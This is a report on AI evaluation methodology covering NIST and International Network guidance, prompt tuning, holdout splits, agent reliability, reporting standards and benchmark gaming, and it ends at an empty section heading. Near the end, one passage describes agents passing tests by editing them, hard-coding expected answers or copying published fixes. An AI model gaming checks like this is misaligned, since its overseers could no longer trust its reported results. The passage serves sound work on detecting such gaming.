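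NIST's news feed showed no announcement of a final version by early December. One possible reason is upheaval at CAISI, which wrote the draft and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), reported in November that the centre had no permanent leader, had lost two directors since April and had stopped publishing its research. It still writes guidance, though, and published a new draft on another kind of evaluation two weeks after that report.

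The International Network completed its own guide in July 2026. It is meant for third-party evaluators who run existing tests. It follows the order of NIST's first two parts, with more on elicitation, but has no counterpart to the third because the Network left out the interpretation of results.

### From objective to benchmark

Both guides start with the objective, the reason for doing the evaluation. The Network then asks evaluators to define the construct, the specific ability they want to measure. It also asks them to write down what the construct includes and excludes, and to measure its component skills separately where they can.

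The Network mentions hiring as a case where the objective decides the metric. Suppose a firm wants a model to screen 100 job applicants, 20 of whom are suitable. Model X picks 40 people, including 19 of the suitable ones. Model Y picks 12, all of them suitable. X has better recall (it found 95% of the suitable applicants, against 60% for Y), and Y has better precision (100% of its picks were suitable, against 47.5% for X). X is the better choice if the firm's priority is to avoid missing good candidates, and Y is better if it has little time for interviews. The firm has to decide which matters more before even a carefully run test can settle which model is better.

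Neither metric shows whether the model turns down suitable women more often than suitable men. Gaps of this sort worried the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other American civil society groups. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) describes applying the draft to the question of whether language models steer home buyers by race when they recommend houses. NFHA concluded that the highest-stakes decisions come in the draft's first part, on what to measure, and that an evaluator can carry out the rest well and still miss the worst harms. The organisations want NIST to call for tests of whether a model treats otherwise identical people differently and whether its results disadvantage some groups more than others.

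The letter is limited evidence because it is an advocacy group's account of one use case and gives no scores. But it is a rare report from someone who tried to use the draft, and it fits the definition of construct validity. Procedures for running a test do not correct a poor choice of what to test.

Evaluators then choose a benchmark. The Network suggests surveying public ones, many of which come installed in Inspect and in Moonshot, a similar tool from Singapore. Evaluators should read some of the items, check what the benchmark's creators claim it measures, and avoid tests so easy that the leading models all score near the top. GPQA Diamond may be becoming too easy, since GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview both scored above 90.

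They should also check that there are enough items, using a power analysis, which estimates how large a test has to be to detect a difference of a given size. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap between two models at the usual 95% standard, the number of items needed is roughly

n ≈ 7.84 × d / g²

where d is the share of items that one model gets right and the other wrong, and g is the gap in their true scores. If two models differ on one item in five and one is 5 points better, the evaluator needs about 630 items. GPQA Diamond has 198.

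Two of the Network's other criteria tend to conflict. It favours benchmarks with published results, which help an evaluator check a new setup. It also wants a low risk of contamination, but the benchmarks with the most published results have usually been public longest. The Network also warns that evaluators who have decided to automate the marking tend to pick abilities that a machine can mark easily, even if they care about something else. It advises them to decide separately whether to automate, and to check a sample of automatic marks against human ones.

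### The same prompt or the best prompt

After choosing the benchmark, the evaluator designs the protocol. The Network takes three principles from NIST: comparability, external validity and cost control. Comparability is harder than cost control because evaluators disagree about what it means to treat two models equally.

An evaluator can give every model the same prompt. This takes little effort, is easy to repeat, and stops the evaluator from putting more work into prompts for a favoured model. It also resembles ordinary use, where people type a question without working out what wording suits the model. But developers train their models on different formats and instructions, so any particular wording will suit some models better than others.

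The alternative is to tune the prompt and settings for each model separately. This comes closer to showing what each model can do, but the result then depends on the evaluator's skill and how long they keep trying.

In an invented example, a laboratory tests models A and B on a large set of questions, and the scores exclude the effects of chance. The common prompt asks for a short answer. Model A handles this well, but model B works best when it can first write a plan in a layout its developer trained it to use.

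| How the laboratory prompts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| The same prompt for both | 74 | 68 |
| One day of tuning for each | 75 | 73 |
| Ten days of tuning for each | 76 | 81 |

Model A wins by 6 points under equal conditions, but model B wins by 5 after ten days' work on each. A laboratory that had time for only one day's work would publish A as the winner, even though it had tuned both models equally hard. Similarly, the two Claude models swapped places on CORE-Bench Hard when the scaffold changed.

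The relevant row depends on the purpose of the evaluation. The first row suits a company that will give the model to its staff without preparation, and the last suits one whose engineers will spend weeks building a product around it. For a government worried about misuse, even ten days may be too few, because a determined criminal could spend longer.

Tuning errors mostly make a model look less able than it is. A bad prompt can hide an ability, but a good one can't create an ability the model lacks, provided that it doesn't give away answers and the model hasn't already seen the items. If three laboratories test model B and get 68, 73 and 81, then 81 is the best estimate of what B can do, and the average of 74 is a poor one. ISO's fallback when there is no certified value is to average many measurements, which would mislead here. Choosing the highest score rewards luck, so evaluators should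 repeat that run on fresh items before trusting it.

The Network's approach is to score every model in the same way, but to choose how strictly to standardise prompts and settings based on the purpose of the test. This rules out the worst practice, scoring a favoured model more leniently.

The Network leaves much to evaluators' judgement, including when to stop tuning. It asks them to record every change they made, why they made it and how it affected the results, so that others can judge whether the test was fair. It sets no minimum effort and does not define equal effort, which could mean the same number of hours, the same number of prompts tried, or tuning each model until its score stops rising. In the invented example, B was still improving quickly after one day while A had almost levelled off, so giving both the same number of hours did not treat them equally.

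Producing a reply and marking it are also harder to separate than the rule implies. A matching rule that looks for the word "ANSWER" penalises a model that writes "Solution", even though the rule is applied identically to every model's text. The Network allows evaluators to refine their marking criteria after seeing early replies. If those replies all come from one model, the criteria will fit the way that model answers.

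The rule works within one laboratory but does little to make scores comparable between laboratories. In the MMLU dispute, each of the three versions of the test applied its own marking rule consistently to every model, which would have satisfied the Network, yet they still produced different scores.

### Keeping the reported items out of the tuning

The Network says that tuning a prompt on the same items used for the final score is one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

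Suppose an evaluator tries ten equally good prompts on the invented model whose result varies on 40 of its 200 tasks, running all 200 tasks with each prompt, and reports the best score. The model's expected score is 70% with every prompt, but chance makes the score vary between runs with a standard deviation of √(40 × ¼) / 200, or about 1.6 points. The highest of ten runs is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the expected score, so the evaluator reports about 72.4%, and the extra 2.4 points come entirely from choosing the luckiest run.

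Tuning the prompt on the test items can inflate the score further. An evaluator who notices that the model failed three items because it confused units might add "check your units" to the prompt. This raises the score on those 200 items but may not help on other questions. If the evaluator also tries ten prompts on one model and only one on its rival, the first model gains an unfair advantage.

To avoid this, the Network recommends dividing the items into three groups that do not overlap:

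| Set | Size | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | About 2–5 items | Trying things by hand and reading the replies |
| Tuning | 70–80% of items | Comparing prompts and settings |
| Evaluation | 20–30% of items | The final score, after tuning has ended |

In the example, the evaluator would pick a prompt using the tuning set and then run it once on the evaluation set. Any luck in the prompt's tuning score would not carry over, so its expected score would be 70% again.

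Holding out items for the final report makes scores on small benchmarks less precise. With 200 items, an evaluator might explore with 5, tune on 150 and report on 45. The standard error of a 70% score is about 6.8 points on 45 items, compared with 3.2 on all 200. The split removes a bias of 2 or 3 points but more than doubles the uncertainty about how the model would do on similar questions.

Comparisons between laboratories are affected more. Many benchmarks come without a split, and the Network tells evaluators to make their own and document it. Two laboratories that each draw 45 items at random will mostly test on different questions, so their scores for the same model would have to differ by about 19 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. If both ran all 200 items with a fixed prompt, a gap of about 4.4 points would be enough. Publishing a common split with the benchmark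 would solve much of this problem.

The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute size of the exploratory and tuning sets is usually what matters. With 5,000 items, an evaluator could tune on a few hundred and report on the rest. Even with 200 items, someone who cares more about a precise score than a perfect prompt might do better to reverse the proportions.

### Logs and debugging

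The Network advises starting with small runs and launching the full test only once they work. Evaluators should keep all model inputs and outputs, including the replies of any model that acted as judge, and label each run as debugging, tuning or final. They should also record the model version, provider, exact version of the test code and all settings.

Following this advice would have revealed some of the faults in the HELM comparison. Anyone who read the Pythia transcripts would have seen that they were empty. But the Network's list of things to record does not include the version of the data software, which changed the items in the product-matching test.

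Results will still vary somewhat despite this record-keeping. Setting the temperature to zero should make a model give the same reply each time, but the Network points out that it often doesn't, for example because the provider processes requests in batches. A provider can also retire a judge model, which breaks the test for everyone who relies on it. NFHA found this to be a serious problem in its housing evaluation. Its staff also had to read the raw data by hand to find invented content and broken prompt templates that the automatic scoring had missed.

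A provider may serve a damaged copy of a model, for instance one compressed too far. To detect this, the Network suggests running the exploratory items and checking that the results roughly match the developer's published scores. Five items can expose a server that returns gibberish, but they are nearly useless for detecting milder damage. A model that should score 90% will get at least four of five items right 92% of the time. If damage has cut its true score to 80%, it will still get at least four right 74% of the time.

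Another weakness of comparing results with the developer's score is that evaluators will look for bugs when their score is far from the developer's and check less carefully when it is close. If the developer's score is too high, this habit biases independent results upwards. The check is still worth making, as CAISI's reproduction of Z.ai's GPQA score showed, but it is better evidence that the setup works than that the score is right.

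All this takes time that small evaluators may not have, and the Network does not settle what they should drop first. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a proposal from INESIA, France's evaluation institute. INESIA suggests that evaluators work out which decision the test will inform and what result would change it, then start with light tests and run deeper ones only if the light tests find something.

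### Agents

The Network's guide fits question-and-answer tests best, and those are becoming less useful for distinguishing the leading models. Tests of agents now matter more for safety decisions, because an agent can break into a computer or delete a database, while a model that only answers questions cannot. The Network left agents out on the grounds that they raise further problems, including reliability, the design of the scaffold and the set-up of the sandbox (the sealed-off environment in which an agent runs its code). It expects many of its practices to apply to agents anyway, and refers readers elsewhere for the rest. NIST's draft covers agents, but only in automated benchmarks.

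Some of the Network's advice applies easily to agent evaluations, which also need a clear objective, consistent marking and full logs. Other parts suit them poorly. CORE-Bench Hard has 45 tasks, so an evaluation set of 20–30% would contain 9 to 13 tasks, and at a success rate of 50% the standard error would be 14 to 17 percentage points. Choosing between equal conditions and best performance also means choosing a scaffold, and changing the scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.5's score on that benchmark by 36 points. The choice of scaffold is therefore the most influential decision in an agent test, but the Network offers no detailed advice on it.

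*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu et al., 2025) reports faults in how many existing agent benchmarks set up or mark their tasks, and offers a checklist for people who build them. For example, τ-bench, which tests customer service agents, counted empty responses as successes. The paper estimates that such faults can make an agent's performance look up to 100% better or worse, in relative terms. Laboratories that ran a faulty benchmark under a common protocol would all get the same distorted score.

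Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) makes a different complaint about the draft. It argues that accuracy, the share of tasks an agent completes, is a poor guide to how reliable the agent is. Two agents could each complete 70% of 100 tasks, one by always failing the same 30 and the other by having a 70% chance on every task. If both attempt every task five times, the first succeeds all five times on 70 tasks and the second on about 17. An employer could give the first agent's 30 failed tasks to people, but couldn't predict which tasks the second would fail.

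One study divides an agent's reliability into consistency across repeated runs, robustness to small changes, predictability (whether the agent can tell when it is likely to fail) and safety (how bad its failures are). The researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five attempts at each task. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Agents often coped with technical faults, such as a service timing out, but failed when someone reworded an instruction.

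If rewording a request can make an agent fail, a single common prompt measures only how each agent handles one wording, and a laboratory that uses a different wording may get a different ranking. The Princeton researchers want NIST to have evaluators deliberately vary the prompts and conditions and report how much the results change. In the draft, NIST treats repeated trials mainly as a way to balance cost against uncertainty, whereas the Princeton group considers the variation between trials worth measuring in itself.

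The researchers describe their findings as preliminary and based on a limited set of benchmarks, and they are recommending their own framework. The models are also at least a year old. But the distinction between accuracy and reliability doesn't depend on their data, and they found a problem that is useful to know about when measuring reliability. Wrong answer keys in τ-bench made agents look overconfident, because confident, correct answers were marked wrong. When the researchers used only tasks with checked answers, predictability scores improved for almost every agent.

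### Other gaps in the Network's guide

The Network also left out red-teaming (attacking a model to find weaknesses in its safeguards), tests that need experts to judge professional-level work, and tests of propensity (how a model tends to behave, as opposed to what it can do). The guide does not cover human uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with a model's help than with, say, an internet search. It also does not explain how to build a new test or interpret a result.

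In August 2026, NIST published a draft, AI 200-2, that ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes as a four-stage method for organisations to build their own evaluations. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft on uplift in November, with comments open until 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The third part of NIST AI 800-2 covers analysing and reporting results, and AI 800-3 covers the statistics.

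The Network names no substitute guidance on red-teaming or propensities. These gaps matter because a capability score cannot show whether a model would misuse an ability or whether its safeguards would stop a user from misusing it. UK AISI expects the Network's next guides to focus particularly on agents.

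## Common formats for reporting results

The two guides leave prompts, tuning and scaffolds to each evaluator's judgement, so evaluators who follow them will still run different tests. A common reporting format lets readers see those differences, though it doesn't remove them. Researchers published at least eight such formats in 2025 and the first half of 2026, some for people to read and some for software.

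### What readers need to know

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), argues that almost every evaluation should come with a confidence interval. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, and the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%, which is roughly how the model might do on other questions of the same kind. If a rival model scores 87, the two intervals overlap, and ISED warns that the rival may be no better.

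Overlap between error bars is only a rough guide to whether two models differ when both answered the same questions. On 1,000 questions, a 2-point lead is more than three standard errors if the models' results differed on 40 questions, but only about 1.4 if they differed on 200. Readers need question-by-question results to tell these cases apart.

To repeat a test, someone needs the model version, prompt, temperature and reply limit, plus the scaffold if the model worked as an agent. To compare two scores, a reader needs those details from both evaluators. To judge whether a score means anything, a reader needs to see some of the questions and know how the evaluator marked the answers. ISED also wants evaluators to state the test's purpose, its limitations and any ties they have to the developer.

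### STREAM

Developers often cite benchmark scores in their model reports as evidence about whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out a standard for reporting those benchmarks, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which has 28 criteria in six groups. They wrote it after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

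| Group | Criteria | Example of what a report must state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which scores would show that the model lacks the dangerous ability |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number of items, and who or what marked the answers |
| Elicitation | 3 | The exact model version, and which safeguards were active |
| Performance | 3 | The number of runs and the uncertainty |
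| Baseline | 5 | How well human experts did, or why there is no human comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | What evidence would have changed the conclusion |

Each criterion has a minimum version worth half a point and a full version worth one point. For the criterion on ruling out a danger, developers earn half a point by stating whether the score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the ability. For the full point, they must give the score ranges, justify them, and state whether they chose them before the run.

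McCaslin and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a multiple-choice test on laboratory troubleshooting, on which science undergraduates score 60%. A model that scores below 60% very probably lacks expert skill, because the test is easier than helping in a real laboratory. A score above 60% is only weak evidence of danger, so the model needs more testing.

The information has to appear in the model report itself. A report that omits expert scores fails that criterion even if the benchmark's creators published them in their own paper. This is strict, but copying the scores takes little work and gives readers the evidence in one place.

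### One score, before and after

Every Eval Ever, from Batzner and colleagues, is a file format with a shared database. Each record has five blocks: where the result came from, which model the evaluator tested and how they accessed it, the settings, the results, and (optionally) the model's answer to each item. The results block also records whether a higher number is better, because a score of 0.31 would be good on a test of toxic language but poor on a programming test.

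Few fields are compulsory. An evaluator has to name the model, the source and the harness, but can leave the settings blank. Batzner and colleagues made most fields optional because a strict format would have excluded most existing results. Their software converts logs from Inspect, HELM and the LM Evaluation Harness, so evaluators who use these tools don't have to fill in anything by hand.

The company Writer tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, on GPQA Diamond. On a typical leaderboard, this would appear as a model name and "84.3%". Reuel and colleagues print the record for the same score, which adds the following:

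| Detail | Entry in the record |
|---|---|
| Evaluator | Writer, a third party |
| Harness | wasp, version 0.3.0 |
| Software running the model | SGLang |
| Source of the questions | A copy of GPQA Diamond on Hugging Face, with its address |
| Metric | Accuracy, from 0 to 1, higher is better |
| Score | 0.8434343434 |
| Date of the test | 18 April 2026 |

The long decimal equals 167/198, which suggests that Writer asked each of the 198 questions once, since an average over several attempts would usually not correspond to a whole number of correct answers. A reader can then calculate a standard error of about 2.6 points.

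However, the printed record doesn't include the temperature, reply limit or prompt, so anyone repeating the test would have to get these from Writer or its harness. The record makes the score much easier to trace but only a little easier to reproduce.

Batzner and colleagues never edit a record after accepting it into their database. If it contains an error, they mark it as retracted or link it to a replacement, so others can still check analyses that relied on it. They also don't decide which of two conflicting scores is right. For example, LLaMA 65B's MMLU scores of 63.7 and 48.8 are both valid records, each with the name of its harness. If the database had existed in 2023, users could have immediately seen the likely cause of the dispute over these scores.

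### Four warnings

Reuel and colleagues built Evaluation Cards on top of Every Eval Ever. The software combines Every Eval Ever's records with benchmark descriptions that a language model compiled from published sources, and it displays four kinds of warning.

| Warning | What the software checks |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether the record gives the temperature and reply limit and, for agents, the harness, plan and limits |
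| Completeness | How many of 28 fields about the test have an entry |
| Provenance | Whether the developer or an outsider reported the score, and what risks the benchmark carries |
| Comparability | Whether scores from different set-ups or organisations differ by more than 5% of the scale |

The software also identifies the exact version and section of the test behind each score. The claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, doesn't specify either. The software traces it to the advanced section of a 500-question version that Artificial Analysis ran.

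Researchers can see which fields are missing, while officials and other non-specialists get a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Reuel and colleagues based these two displays on interviews with about a dozen people who run evaluations or use them in policy work. Most were in North America, and all came from the team's own networks.

Combining sources automatically can introduce errors. The description attached to Writer's GPQA Diamond score is for the full GPQA benchmark of 448 questions, not the smaller Diamond subset, so a reader who relied on it would think the score more precise than it is. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the software lists two scores for "Llama 3.2", 20.9% from Hugging Face and 61.8% from the non-profit Arcadia Impact. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two organisations may well have tested different models.

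### Writing the plan first

Evaluators fill in all these formats after running a test, so a misleading report can still meet their requirements. An evaluator who tries ten prompts and reports only the highest-scoring run can fill in every field truthfully for that run.

*PREP-Eval v1.0*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, borrows preregistration from psychology. Before collecting the main data, evaluators set their goals, choose a method and specify the analysis, then submit this plan to a public repository that records the date. Their final report has to explain any departure from the plan. If the plan mentioned one prompt and the report gives the best result from ten prompts, readers can see the change and ask about it.

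Evaluators who register a plan may still change it, as they often have to when a pilot run reveals a problem. A team can run the whole test privately and register the plan afterwards, so registration works better against self-deception than against fraud. Registration is also rare. Evaluation Cards has a field for a link to a registered plan, but it is empty for every benchmark in the collection.

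### Whether the formats fit together

Other proposals include Audit Cards, which record the circumstances of an evaluation, such as the evaluator's resources and whether anyone independent reviewed the work. EvalCards, a separate project from Evaluation Cards, is a general framework for what to report alongside a result. Eval Factsheets are structured forms for documenting how an evaluation works. *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes VERSIO-AI, a reporting guideline for studies that test off-the-shelf models. It is meant to be used on its own only where no existing guideline, such as those in medicine, applies.

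Every Eval Ever feeds into Evaluation Cards, which Anka Reuel and colleagues plan to link to PREP-Eval and Audit Cards. Reuel is an author of all four, so they are more like parts of one programme than competing formats.

STREAM is separate from the other formats, so a developer whose model report met all 28 of its criteria would still have to enter the results again for Every Eval Ever. Every Eval Ever also has no dedicated field for the threat that a test is meant to assess. EvalCards and Eval Factsheets overlap with the benchmark documentation in Evaluation Cards, and few evaluators will want to fill in all three.

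Reuel and colleagues argue that another standard alone would not fix fragmented reporting, and that forms completed by hand have rarely caught on. Their software therefore gathers what evaluators have already published. This seems the most promising approach because it requires the least work from evaluators, but it can't recover details that nobody published. They also acknowledge that a successful common layer could crowd out better ideas.

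### What evaluators leave out

In June 2026 the Evaluation Cards collection covered 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric, and 96.5% of these lacked at least one field needed to rerun the test. The reply limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. No agent result included the plan or the limits.

Developers and third parties both reported results for 180 model-benchmark pairs. On average, developers filled in 0.0% of the basic fields and third parties filled in 16.6%.

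These figures describe what reached the database, which may be less than the evaluator published. For example, a developer could state the temperature in an appendix that nobody copied into the record. Third parties may do better partly because more of them use harnesses that log settings automatically, in which case the gap reflects their tools as well as their openness.

The check is lenient about prompts. A question-and-answer result passes if it gives a temperature and a reply limit, even if the prompt is missing. Changing the prompt alone can move a score by several points, so the true share of results that a stranger could rerun from the record is probably below 3.5%.

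The collection leans towards English-language tests and the largest models, and it contains only results that someone contributed or that software could collect. The database behind it, Every Eval Ever, has a similar problem. When Batzner and colleagues analysed it in May 2026, 71% of the runs came from alphaXiv, a website built around research papers, so they also calculated averages that gave each of the 31 source formats equal weight. In those averages, 23% of results included a temperature and 27% included the provider. This is less bleak than the 96.5% figure, but most results still lacked these details.

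Median completeness was even lower for the documentation of the benchmarks themselves, at 10.7%, or three of the 28 fields. This is mostly because the software that compiles descriptions automatically had covered only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks used to test GPT-5, those with a description were 93% complete and the rest 11%. Benchmarks without a description may still be well documented in their creators' papers.

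### Three developers' reports

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) manually checked the spring 2025 model reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM. For most of the tests, two analysts judged each criterion separately, then all three authors settled disagreements. They also sent their assessments to the companies for comment.

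Of the 23 criteria in the overall count, 16 were fully or partly met by at least one report, and eight of these were fully met. The total is probably below 28 because some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic graders. No single report came close to meeting 16. OpenAI met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one biology test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19.

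All three used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio built to measure how well a model can solve problems in virology experiments. Only Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its result, and only the other two gave human scores, so each could have improved its report by including both.

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed progress but not whether the model had reached a worrying level of capability. Reed and colleagues added human expert scores from other publications. Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the others. One of these comparisons is shaky because the virology experts had taken a harder form of the test than the model.

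None of the reports gave an example question, a full account of the elicitation, or the evidence that would have led the developer to a different conclusion about risk. Anthropic's report covered a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons, but without an example, readers couldn't tell whether the questions asked for simple facts or for the kind of planning that would help an attacker.

Reed and colleagues chose reports that were among the most detailed of their time, so the rest of the industry was probably doing worse. All three researchers also helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree with some of their judgements. The model reports predate STREAM, so the comparison can't show whether the standard has had any effect. Nobody appears to have published a follow-up comparison. In October 2025 Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports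 were becoming more detailed, but there is still no count to confirm it.

### Good reports of poor tests

McCaslin and colleagues state that STREAM grades only how evaluations are reported. A model report can meet the standard even if its evaluations are badly flawed, as long as it gives outsiders enough information to notice the flaws. They warn against using STREAM to judge whether a model is safe.

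In the o3 report, for example, OpenAI stated that it had used a form of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picks a single answer. On that form, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, so o3 appeared to be no better. SecureBio later recommended a harder form, in which the model has to identify every correct answer, and on that one o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format it used, but the improvement showed only on the harder form, perhaps because the easier one could not distinguish between the two models.

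Disclosure helps people find faults. In the HELM comparison, people discovered Pythia's empty replies because Stanford had published the model's answers to each item. A full list of settings would not have revealed them. But item-by-item answers are optional in Every Eval Ever, and few evaluators publish them in a standard form.

A format can also lead developers to focus on completing it rather than on evaluating well. Reuel and colleagues expect some developers to present a high completeness score as proof of a good evaluation, so Evaluation Cards has no grades or pass marks. ISED also warns that overly rigid formats could encourage gaming. McCaslin and colleagues tried to limit gaming by making their questions specific. For instance, they ask whether someone independent reviewed the answer key, because a developer could answer a vaguer question about how it built the test with a paragraph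 of generalities.

### What to keep secret

Publishing some details could help an attacker, such as questions about making a pathogen more harmful or a list of the prompts that got past a model's safeguards. Publishing questions also risks contamination. Developers may also have commercial reasons to keep their elicitation methods secret.

ISED's proposal is to publish as much as possible by default and to adjust the rest to the audience.

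| Audience | What evaluators would share |
|---|---|
| The public | The purpose, the method, how they built and checked the dataset, and perhaps invented sample questions |
| Trusted bodies, such as government institutes | Sensitive material, under controls |
| The developer | Detailed findings, including weaknesses in the model |

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) proposes a similar limit on disclosure for benchmarks that regulators rely on. It argues for disclosing procedures, governance, the question writers' credentials and validity checks, but not necessarily the questions in use. Regulators would also learn how difficult the questions are, whether anyone has tested for contamination, and when the benchmark last changed.

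STREAM allows developers to leave out a sensitive detail if they show it to an independent third party, such as a government institute, which confirms this in the model report. A developer who cites security without such a statement gets no credit. This makes it harder to use secrecy as an excuse, but readers have to trust the third party's judgement instead of checking the evidence themselves. The reliability of that judgement depends on the third party's independence and how much time it had to review the evidence.

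Developers often don't need to withhold everything. McCaslin and colleagues show how a developer could black out the name of a pathogen and the laboratory steps in a sample question while still showing readers what kind of answer it requires and how long a good answer is. Reed and colleagues add that publishing a single example carries far less risk of contamination than publishing the whole test. The developers in their comparison could probably have published an example safely.

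ISED proposes that evaluators always keep part of a test hidden to protect it from contamination. The hidden part also lets them check for contamination. Suppose an evaluator splits 1,000 questions at random and publishes 300. If a later model scores 85% on the published questions and 75% on the hidden ones, the gap is nearly four standard errors, and contamination is the likely explanation. With only 50 questions hidden, the same gap would be about 1.6 standard errors, which is weak evidence of contamination.

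Another reason ISED hides a large share of the questions is that developers can use published questions to generate similar ones and train on those, which raises scores even if none of the original questions appear in the training data. Third-party evaluators still debate how much to hold back.

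## Shared tests, and how they are gamed

When many organisations use the same benchmark, a high score on it can bring customers, investors and press coverage, so developers have a reason to raise the score in whatever way is easiest. Gaming a benchmark means raising the score without raising the ability it is meant to measure. The main reason for evaluators to keep questions secret is that developers could gain from knowing them in advance.

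### What a shared test provides

A shared benchmark puts models on one scale. CAISI could compare GLM-5.2 with Mythos Preview because both had answered the same 198 questions. Sharing also saves evaluators from paying experts to write new questions. And because it leaves a record of past results, someone who runs a 2023 benchmark with its 2023 protocol can compare a new model with models their developers withdrew years ago.

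Shared tests also give developers a common goal. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, credit public benchmarks with speeding up research. Within a year of the launch of GLUE, an early collection of language tasks, models had almost no room left to improve on it.

Developers seem to improve where a shared test shows them lagging. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, studied ratings from Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, between March 2024 and September 2026. For every 10 points further a developer trailed the leader in a category such as coding or creative writing, its next release improved by about 4.8 points more in that category. The pattern held for 10 of the 12 developers with enough releases to measure. But Raman and colleagues don't claim that the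 ranking caused it, and a developer whose model was bad at coding would want to fix that for its customers anyway. The ratings also can't separate improvement in coding from improvement in pleasing Arena's voters.

### How the score pulls away from the ability

Suppose a developer has ten weeks to improve a model before release. The model's ability and benchmark score both start at 60. A week of general work raises both by 1 point. A week of work aimed only at the benchmark raises the score by 4 points the first time, then by 3, 2 and 1, but doesn't change ability. The developer values a point of ability at 1, because customers notice it, and a point of score at v, which grows as more people rely on the benchmark.

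A general week is therefore worth 1 + v to the developer, and the first benchmark week is worth 4v. The developer chooses whichever is worth more.

| Value of a point of score (v) | Weeks spent on the benchmark | Ability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 69 | 73 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 68 | 75 |
| 3 | 3 | 67 | 76 |

When little depends on the benchmark, its score matches ability exactly. By the last row, the score has risen 16 points but ability has risen only 7. A rival model improved only through general work, reaching 71 on both, would be the better model but would score 5 points lower. If the rival's developer games the benchmark equally hard, the ranking is right again, but both models are worse than they could have been.

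The example relies on two conditions that *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) also identifies in its simulation of developers, benchmarks and customers. The paper finds that gaming emerges, even if nobody intends to cheat, when the benchmark rewards different things from those customers need and when developers learn that working on the benchmark raises scores faster than working for customers.

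In *Leaderboard Incentives*, Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) analyse competition between developers who each have a model of fixed hidden quality and can put effort into inflating its score. They prove that current benchmarks create a game with no Nash equilibrium, meaning that whatever the developers choose, at least one could do better by changing its choice alone. Roughly, a developer just behind can gain by putting in a little more effort, and one far ahead can save effort by putting in less. They propose that the evaluator tune every model on the same small set of practice examples before testing it. In the example above, this would give every model the easy benchmark-specific gains, so a developer would get nothing from pursuing them. However, the evaluator would need permission to train each model, which developers of closed models may well refuse.

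### Routes to a higher score

Contamination is the simplest route. If a model can solve a share a of a benchmark's items and has memorised the answers to a random share c of them, its expected score is

a + c(1 − a)

A model that can solve 70% of a test's items and has memorised a random tenth of the test scores 73%. A model that can solve 40% and has memorised the same share scores 46%. Contamination therefore raises the weaker model's score by twice as much and narrows the gap between them.

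Truong and colleagues cite a 2023 case in which GPT-4 solved all ten easy problems from before 2021 on Codeforces, a programming contest site, but none of ten recent ones. Chance can't plausibly explain a difference that large, though the newer problems may have been somewhat harder. Such contamination needn't be deliberate, since developers train on much of the public internet, which includes contest problems.

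Developers can also train on questions that resemble the test's, which is one reason ISED wants a large share of any test hidden. *The Benchmark Trap* describes developers doing this deliberately, and argues that the effect is similar to memorisation. The line between practice and gaming is unclear, because a model trained on thousands of physics questions may learn physics, or it may learn patterns common to four-option physics questions.

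On a leaderboard that averages ten benchmarks, a developer whose model trails the leader by 2 points could take first place by raising its score on one benchmark by more than 20 points. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats the benchmarks as voters and the models as candidates, and studies how many benchmarks a developer would have to train on to win the election. In the worst case, no efficient algorithm can find the smallest set. That offers limited protection, because a developer could train on all of them.

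A developer can report results selectively without changing its model. If two equally good models take ten independent tests, each has about a one in five chance of leading the other by more than two standard errors on at least one test. The leading model's developer can publish that result and leave out the other nine. Developers can also try several reasoning levels, scaffolds and numbers of attempts, and report only the most favourable results.

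Agents can also game a test in ways the developer may not know about. An agent that has to make a program pass its tests could edit the tests, write code that returns the expected answers without doing the calculation, or look up the published fix online. The grader would record a pass in each case. Everyone who uses the same grader has the same loophole, and more capable agents may be better at finding it. Evaluators can block the obvious shortcuts by cutting off internet access and restoring the original tests before marking, but they have to read a record of the agent's actions to find the others.

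### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

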